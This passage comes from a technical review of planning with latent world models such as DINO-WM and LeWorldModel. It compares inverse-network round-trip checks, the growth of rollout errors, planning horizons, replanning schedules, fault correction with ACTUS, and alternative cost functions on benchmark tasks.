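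In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing for consistent but wrong predictions. They trained one inverse network on real transitions and another on the model's predicted transitions, then tested each on both kinds. In some models, the network trained on predictions recovered actions almost perfectly from predicted transitions but did much worse on real ones. The predictor had encoded its input action in a form that real images don't share. DINO-WM checkpoints also showed a mismatch between real and predicted transitions.

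This is a good reason to train the inverse network only on real transitions, as Tian and colleagues do. The method in *FICReg* also trains the inverse network on real transitions, then freezes it and uses it to train the predictor. But a predictor trained this way would probably have small residuals even where it is wrong, so the same network would be a poor check during planning.

Chen and colleagues also found that this mismatch doesn't always spoil planning. They trained variants of LeWorldModel to make actions easier to recover from either real or predicted transitions. On Cube, training on real transitions raised success from 74% to 84%, while training on predicted ones raised it to only 78%. But on PushT and TwoRoom, training on predicted transitions did at least as well as training on real ones.

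None of these experiments measures how often an adversarial plan passes the round-trip check. To find out, one could execute many plans and compare the residuals of the failed plans with those of the successful ones. Tian and colleagues report this kind of comparison for the predicted cost and several novelty scores, but not for their own residual.

### Search pressure on the inverse network

Because the search minimizes the residual like any other penalty, it may find actions and predicted states for which the inverse network is wrong. Such a plan requires errors in two networks instead of one, but its residual only has to be small enough that the inequality above no longer holds, not zero. Tian and colleagues note that attacks designed against a particular detector of adversarial images can bypass it.

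They did not test a search aimed at the inverse network. The nearest evidence comes from running CEM for longer:

| Open-loop success | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, 60 iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| CEM with check, 30 iterations | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CEM with check, 60 iterations | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On Wall, success fell by 11 percentage points with the longer search, both with and without the check. The check produced much better plans but did not stop them from getting worse as the search continued. The search may have started to exploit the inverse network, or it may have kept exploiting the predictor in ways that the residual did not capture. The residuals of the plans that failed after 60 iterations would help distinguish these explanations. Cube and TwoRoom show no clear decline, and tripling the number of candidates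 did not reduce success on Wall, which was 0.78.

Tian and colleagues used only CEM and MPPI. Gradient planning would be a harder test because it can differentiate the residual through both the inverse network and the predictor. A direct test would be to search for plans that fail in the simulator despite having a low predicted cost and a low residual.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

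An agent can test a model's prediction by executing part of the plan and comparing the prediction with the next image. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured the prediction error for robots controlled by models that predict both actions and future images. Successful episodes usually had smaller errors than failed ones. But on some tasks, such as turning on a faucet, failed episodes had smaller errors because the robot stalled and the model could easily predict the nearly static scene.

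A weak motor causes the same problem, because it moves the robot less than commanded, which can make the next image easier to predict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, therefore look at the direction of the error in feature space as well as its size. Their method, ACTUS, assumes that a fault changes every command in the same way, for example by rotating it or scaling it down.

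ACTUS runs the frozen predictor with different possible faults and looks for the one that best explains the images the robot has observed. If $T(\delta)$ is the change that fault $\delta$ makes to a command, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \sum_t \big\| z_{t+1} - p\big(z_t,\, T(\delta)\,a_t\big) \big\|^2_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} .$$

The subscript means that directions in which the predictor is normally inaccurate count for less. ACTUS measures this normal error beforehand on episodes without a fault. Once it detects a change with high confidence, it replans and sends $T(\hat\delta)^{-1}a$ in place of each planned action $a$. For example, if a fault turns every command 30 degrees to the left, a command of (1, 0) moves the robot by (0.87, 0.5). ACTUS would send (0.87, −0.5), and the robot would move by (1, 0) as planned.

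On PushT with DINO-WM, random faults reduced the success rate from 0.780 to 0.540, and ACTUS raised it to 0.720. A planner given the true fault from the start reached only 0.733, partly because some corrected commands exceed the permitted range. On Cube, the success rate was 0.500 without a fault and 0.359 with one, and ACTUS raised the latter to 0.429.

These results depend on combining data from 50 episodes with the same fault, which let ACTUS detect most faults after a single block of actions. A robot working alone needs longer. In a test on Cube with LeWorldModel, it took up to sixteen consecutive episodes to get 86% of the benefit of knowing the true fault. Li and colleagues also tried ACTUS on a physical arm whose base joint was off by 10 degrees, using a LeWorldModel trained on that arm. The median reaching error fell from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm.

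ACTUS and the round-trip check solve different problems. ACTUS corrects for changes in the robot and treats the predictor's usual errors as background noise. In the DINO-WM tests, it raised no false alarms on the held-out episodes without a fault, so it would leave the planner's choices in those episodes unchanged. It therefore does not help with the 22% of PushT episodes that DINO-WM fails when the motors work properly.

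## Tests of planning horizon and replanning

Planning over a shorter horizon gives prediction errors fewer steps to build up, while replanning more often from new observations means the agent can correct its course sooner. The horizon and the replanning interval are separate settings. In the notation of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the planner searches over $h$ actions and executes the first $k \le h$ before planning again.

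A DINO-WM agent that imagines $h = 5$ action blocks may execute all five before replanning ($k = 5$) or only the first ($k = 1$). Lowering $h$ reduces the accumulated prediction error that the search can exploit. With a lower $k$, the agent executes less of a bad plan before it observes what went wrong, though each individual search is no more reliable.

### How errors grow over a rollout

Let $z_t$ be the features of the image that the agent would really see after $t$ steps of a plan, and $\hat z_t$ the features that the model predicts. Both start from the same image, so the error $e_t = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|$ is zero at the start. At each later step, the error has two sources:

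$$\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} = \big[p(\hat z_t, a_t) - p(z_t, a_t)\big] + \big[p(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of starting the prediction from a slightly wrong state. The second is the error that the predictor would make even from the right state. Suppose the second is never larger than $\varepsilon$, and one step of the predictor never magnifies a difference between two states by more than a factor $L$. Then

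$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, then $e_2 \le \varepsilon(1 + L)$, and after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

If $L = 1$, the sum is $T\varepsilon$. *ATLAS* (2026) proves this bound for a whole set of candidate plans, and *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term for an error in the starting state. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived an earlier version for probability distributions over states. The bound also limits how much a prediction can underestimate the distance to the goal, since that underestimate is at most $e_T$.

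With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound depends heavily on $L$:

| $L$ | After 5 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 47 |

DINO-WM covers 25 environment actions with five predictions. The middle column would apply if each prediction had the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$ as a single-action prediction, but both are usually larger for a predictor that jumps five actions at a time. If it did no better than chaining five single-action predictions, it could have $\varepsilon = 0.74$ and $L = 2.49$, and the bound over 25 actions would again be 47. Skipping frames helps only if training on the longer jumps produces a better predictor than that.

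The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. $L$ must be large enough for the pair of states that the predictor drives apart most, but many steps bring states closer together. For example, two agents at different distances from a wall end up in nearly the same place if both push against it. The bound also adds errors as if they all pointed in the same direction, but they can partly cancel. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) therefore uses a measured 20-step growth factor as a practical monitor, not as a certified constant.

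*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured how prediction error grew in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. After one prediction, the error was 7% of that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. It was 9% after five predictions and 19% after fifteen, which cover 75 environment steps. The baseline's error also tends to grow with time, so the model's absolute error probably rose faster than these percentages, but it did not grow uncontrollably.

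Those rollouts followed recorded actions, so a searched plan may have a much larger $\varepsilon$.

Jia and colleagues tested longer rollouts with DINO-WM itself. When they moved the goal from 30 to 60 environment steps away and doubled the rollout from six to twelve blocks, CEM solved 7 of 32 PushT tasks. In 13 of the 25 failures, the model ranked one of CEM's failing candidates at least as high as the known solution, compared with 3 of 20 failures at the shorter distance. These failures rose from 5% to 41% of all tasks. Failures in which the search missed a solution that the model ranked above CEM's candidates rose less, from 27% to 38%.

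This is the most direct evidence that longer rollouts in DINO feature space give the search more errors to exploit. It comes from a small development experiment, and the effect depends on the predictor. JEPA-WM uses the same frozen encoder, but 18 of its 19 failures at the longer distance were still search failures.

### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Short rollouts may give the search fewer chances to exploit the model, but they may also end long before the agent could reach the goal. The planner then has to score a plan by an intermediate state.

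Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far away a target can be before the planner loses its guidance. They trained predictors with the same architecture on five frozen encoders: DINOv2 and the video encoders V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. The tasks came from Metaworld, and each control step covered two environment actions. Their ranking test works as follows:

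1. Start from a frame in a successful expert demonstration.
2. Take the expert's next five control steps and 100 random action sequences of the same length.
3. Roll out each sequence and find the predicted state closest to a target frame from later in the demonstration.
4. Count how many random sequences come closer to the target than the expert's.

The **plannable range** is the largest tested target distance at which at most 10% of the random sequences rank ahead of the expert's. Guessing would put half of them ahead. On four tasks with doors and drawers, the range was ten control steps for DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1 and five for the other three encoders. Experts needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish the sixteen tasks in the main evaluation.

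Making the predictor up to 81 times larger did not extend the range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended it from five steps to ten for V-JEPA 2.1, but training on even longer rollouts brought no further gain. Predicting further ahead during planning did help. For a target twenty steps away, V-JEPA 2.1 ranked 33% of the random sequences above the expert's with a five-step rollout, and none with a twenty-step rollout.

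Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether prediction errors cause the short range by replacing the world model with the simulator. The planner still planned five steps ahead, but every prediction was now exact, and it minimized the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. Success over sixteen tasks was 92% for targets five steps ahead and 41% for targets twenty steps ahead.

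A perfect predictor makes no overoptimistic predictions for the planner to exploit, so these failures have another cause. A gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it, which at first takes the gripper further from the target state. A five-step rollout ends before the detour brings it closer. With the target twenty steps ahead, the learned model with V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 40% of the time, about as often as the exact simulator.

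When a goal lies beyond the planning horizon, a planner can appear to exploit model errors even if it doesn't. In Metaworld's official protocol, the goal is 100 environment steps ahead, but the rollouts of Jia and colleagues' planner covered only 30. In all 44 failed episodes, the model scored one of CEM's candidates above the expert's first 30 actions, but an exact model might have ranked them the same way. Jia and colleagues therefore based their diagnosis of Metaworld on shorter tasks with goals at the end of the rollout, so a goal beyond the horizon can't explain the 67 failures on those tasks.

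The ranking test provides little evidence about exploitation, because the random sequences were not optimized against the model. A predictor can rank an expert's actions above 100 random alternatives and still rank an adversarial plan that a search would find even higher. Alrasheed and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the alternatives were the expert's own actions with added noise and the rollout ran to a target twenty steps ahead. With V-JEPA 2.1, 13% of these alternatives ranked ahead of the expert's actions, compared with 34% with DINOv2. DINOv2 had ranked first of the five encoders in the original test but came fourth here. Its features may be better for separating sensible plans from random ones than for ordering similar plans, which CEM has to do late in its search.

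### Success with longer rollouts, feedback and subgoals

Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the simulated arm, with 20 episodes on each of the sixteen tasks. All results in this table use V-JEPA 2.1, not DINOv2:

| Rollout | Target | No new images | New image after every control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | image of the completed task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps, smaller search | image of the completed task | not tested | 47% |
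| 30 steps | image of the completed task | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps | expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | not tested | 76% |

Without new images, the agent still searched at every step, but it started each search from its own predicted state. New images added seven percentage points with the short rollout and 16 with the long one. Observing the current state helps less if the planner can't identify which actions lead toward the goal. The smaller search used as much computation as the five-step planner, so the benefit of a longer rollout doesn't depend on using more computation.

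Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot would not normally have. The predictor also mattered, since an untrained one given the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes in an earlier test with three encoders.

That earlier test used DINOv2, V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 as encoders. Averaged over the three encoders and four door and drawer tasks, success with a five-step rollout was 31% without feedback, 35% with feedback, and 76% with both feedback and nearby subgoals. In a separate comparison with feedback, DINOv2 did best when the target was a goal image or a subgoal twenty steps ahead, and V-JEPA 2.1 did best with subgoals five steps ahead. The pattern therefore seems to hold for DINOv2, but the percentages in the table don't measure its performance.

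Prediction errors may still have limited the longer rollouts. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five to twenty steps raised success from 17% to 37% with V-JEPA 2.1 and from 4% to 55% with the exact simulator. The two planners measured distance differently, so prediction error alone doesn't explain the difference between their gains. In the tests without new images, the thirty-step rollout helped on average but lowered success on closing a door from 85% to 35%.

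These planners scored only 300 sequences per decision, in three rounds, compared with 9,000 in thirty rounds for DINO-WM. A more thorough search might find many more errors to exploit in a thirty-step rollout that works with 300 sequences, but Alrasheed and colleagues did not test this. They did increase the search tenfold on three failing tasks, and success stayed at zero in 60 episodes.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested even fewer candidates, again with V-JEPA 2.1 and nearby subgoals. The model chose among eight action sequences proposed by a policy trained on expert demonstrations, and success rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the model achieved 82% of the gain from scoring the same proposals with the simulator. Prediction errors could do little harm because the eight candidates were not optimized and the rollout was only five steps long.

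They also varied how long the agent acted before it saw a new image. On four variants of familiar tasks, with subgoals, the agent's success rate stayed above 90% with up to ten control steps between images, but the agent failed with 25.

The evidence from real robots comes from recordings, and no robot executed the plans. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the ranking test on 2,958 usable episodes of a WidowX arm from BridgeData V2. Their predictors had ranges of zero to five frames, or at most one second. A range of zero means that the recorded actions missed the 10% threshold at every tested distance. V-JEPA-2-AC, which they did not retrain for this robot, favored the recorded actions for a target one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten frames. The recordings have no success labels, so a recorded action may not be the best one.

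### Replanning after an adversarial plan

Tian and colleagues measured how much replanning helps on the tasks where they had found adversarial plans. The agent executed one full plan, looked at the result, and executed a second. The table gives success rates for CEM with and without their round-trip check:

| | Wall (DINO-WM) | Cube (LeWorldModel) | TwoRoom (LeWorldModel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
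| One plan, with check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Replanning, with check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Wall, the replanning protocol raises CEM's success rate from 39% to about 88%. About 34 points of that gain come from the second plan. The other 15 come from a shorter search, because the protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, when the first plan solves 54% of the problems.

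The second plan solved about three quarters of the problems that the first had not solved, but it also gave the agent more time to move. Nobody has reported how well replanning works on Wall with the full 30 iterations.

The limits of replanning are clearer on Cube. The second plan solved only about one in six of the problems the first had failed to solve, and the check raised success by another 11 points. If the arm drops a cube far from its target, it has to grasp the cube again before it can recover.

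Zhang and Li separated the effect of replanning from the effects of extra time and a shorter search. Every episode lasted 30 environment steps. The agent either executed one plan of six blocks or planned again after each block, with 144 episodes per setting. The table gives success rates in percent for DINO-WM, where a small search scores 320 sequences per plan and a full search scores 9,000:

| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Full search, one plan | Full search, replanning |
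|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 57 | 83 | 75 | 85 |
| PushT | 17 | 41 | 62 | 69 |
| Wall | 16 | 32 | 65 | 73 |

With the full search, replanning added only 7 to 10 points. It helped the small search more, partly because every new plan is another chance to find good actions. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches beat a single full search while scoring about a fifth as many action sequences. On PushT, a single full search was better. In a test with JEPA-WM that matched the total number of sequences scored, a single plan solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning solved 52.

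This fits what Jia and colleagues found about PushT, where most failures occurred because the search missed a solution. They also ran DINO-WM on 65 PushT tasks with replanning after every block of actions. Full success rose only from 47 to 50 tasks, and the number of tasks where the block ended in the right place, regardless of the pusher's position, fell from 55 to 52. In DINO-WM's original results, replanning also helped only a little on PushT, but it produced large gains on Wall and PointMaze.

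The best interval between plans can also change within a task. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, derived a bound on the extra cost of executing $m$ steps of a plan before replanning. One term in the bound is proportional to

$$m\,\big(L^{(m)}\big)^2 E,$$

where $E$ is the total prediction error over the executed stretches and $L^{(m)}$ is the most that the real dynamics can magnify a disturbance over up to $m$ steps. In the worst case, $L^{(m)}$ grows exponentially with $m$. When a robot opens a door, for example, a small hand movement near the hinge turns the door much further than the same movement at the edge.

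Their method, AdaReP, keeps executing a plan while the observed state stays close to the predicted one. It replans when the difference exceeds a threshold

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\, e^{-\alpha_\delta \bar d}\, e^{-\alpha_L \bar L},$$

which shrinks as the recent prediction error $\bar d$ or the estimated sensitivity $\bar L$ rises. The constants $\epsilon_0$, $\alpha_\delta$ and $\alpha_L$ set the base threshold and how fast it shrinks. On a physical Franka arm, AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, and it made over 80% fewer calls to the model.

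None of these tests used DINO-WM, although AdaReP can compare images through DINO features. When it did, noise or blur in the images made it replan unnecessarily. Such a monitor could interrupt an adversarial plan soon after execution departs from the prediction, but it would react too late if the first wrong prediction concerned a step that the agent can't undo.

### When the distance or the scored step is at fault

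Replanning and better predictions can't fix a score that prefers the wrong outcome. To see how often DINO features cause this problem, Zhang and Li executed 64 candidates from the last round of a small CEM search. They ranked the candidates once by the predicted features and once by the features of the image that each candidate really reached. They measured the quality of the top choice by its **normalized regret**, which is 0 for always picking the best candidate and 1 for picking at random. The results for DINO-WM were:

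| Task | Ranked by predicted features | Ranked by real features |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| PushT | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | 0.50 | 0.42 |

On PointMaze, nearly all the regret came from the predictor. On PushT and Wall, most of it remained even with exact predictions, so the feature distance was the larger source. The distance mattered more here than Lu and colleagues found, perhaps because regret also counts small differences between candidates that all succeed or all fail. On PushT, poor ranking caused few of the failures. After a small search, the last round contained a working candidate in 24% of episodes, and the top-ranked candidate worked in 17%. After a full search, the figures were 64% and 62%.

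Other evidence against feature distance comes from models that learn their own encoders. In Singh's tests on TwoRoom, the planner predicted 25 environment steps ahead, but some goals were 100 steps away. Singh compared the feature distance between pairs of images with the real distance between the agent's positions in them. Feature distance rose quickly at first, leveled off at a real distance of about 80 units and fell slightly beyond about 120. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent ended further from the goal than it started.

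Singh then replaced the cost and left the encoder, predictor and rollout length unchanged. One new cost used the distance between positions decoded from the features. The other used a small network that estimates how many steps separate two images, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording. The table gives success over 50 episodes per setting:

| Cost | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away |
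|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 98% |

The estimated number of steps worked best because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the estimate was on average 24% higher when the wall separated them, whereas the feature distance was 4% lower. A short rollout can therefore be enough for a distant goal if the planning objective measures progress along a possible route.

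A learned cost also adds a network that can make errors on predicted features. On the original LeWorldModel checkpoint, whose predictions were less accurate, planning with feature distance solved 14% of the distant problems and planning with decoded positions solved 70%. Planning with the estimated number of steps solved only 34%, even after Singh had trained the estimator on both real and predicted features. These results cover one simple environment, and nobody has reported the same measurements for DINO features. On Wall, at least, Jia and colleagues found that DINO-WM usually assigned a lower cost to a route through the door than to CEM's failed plans when the rollout could reach the goal.

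*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a planner that used feature distance stopped near the wall. With the same world model but a cost based on the time between states, the planner went through the doorway.

Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, ruled out prediction errors by evaluating plans with the true physics of small simulated environments. The planner searched three steps ahead and replanned after every action. With an encoder trained by LeWorldModel's method, it failed to reach the most distant goals in 54% of cup-sliding trials and 42% of trials near a cliff. The rates were about the same with learned predictions. In most failures, the cup tipped over or the agent fell, which replanning couldn't undo. An encoder trained to place states far apart if one can't be reached from the other brought the failure rate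 close to zero.

A planner that scores only the last predicted state can also fail to reach the goal, even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the goal is two blocks away and the planner predicts five blocks ahead. A plan that waits for three blocks and then moves gets the same score as one that moves at once and stays at the goal. If the agent executes only the first block before it plans again, it may wait, find another plan that starts by waiting, and never arrive.

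In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in models like LeWorldModel, which learn their own encoders. They repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom by scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan that the agent would execute. Summing the cost over all predicted steps helped substantially on a broader set of tasks. Neither change was enough when the agent first had to move away from its goal to reach a distant door. In that case, the best planner with a single cost succeeded in 26.5% of episodes, while planners that used intermediate waypoints succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%.
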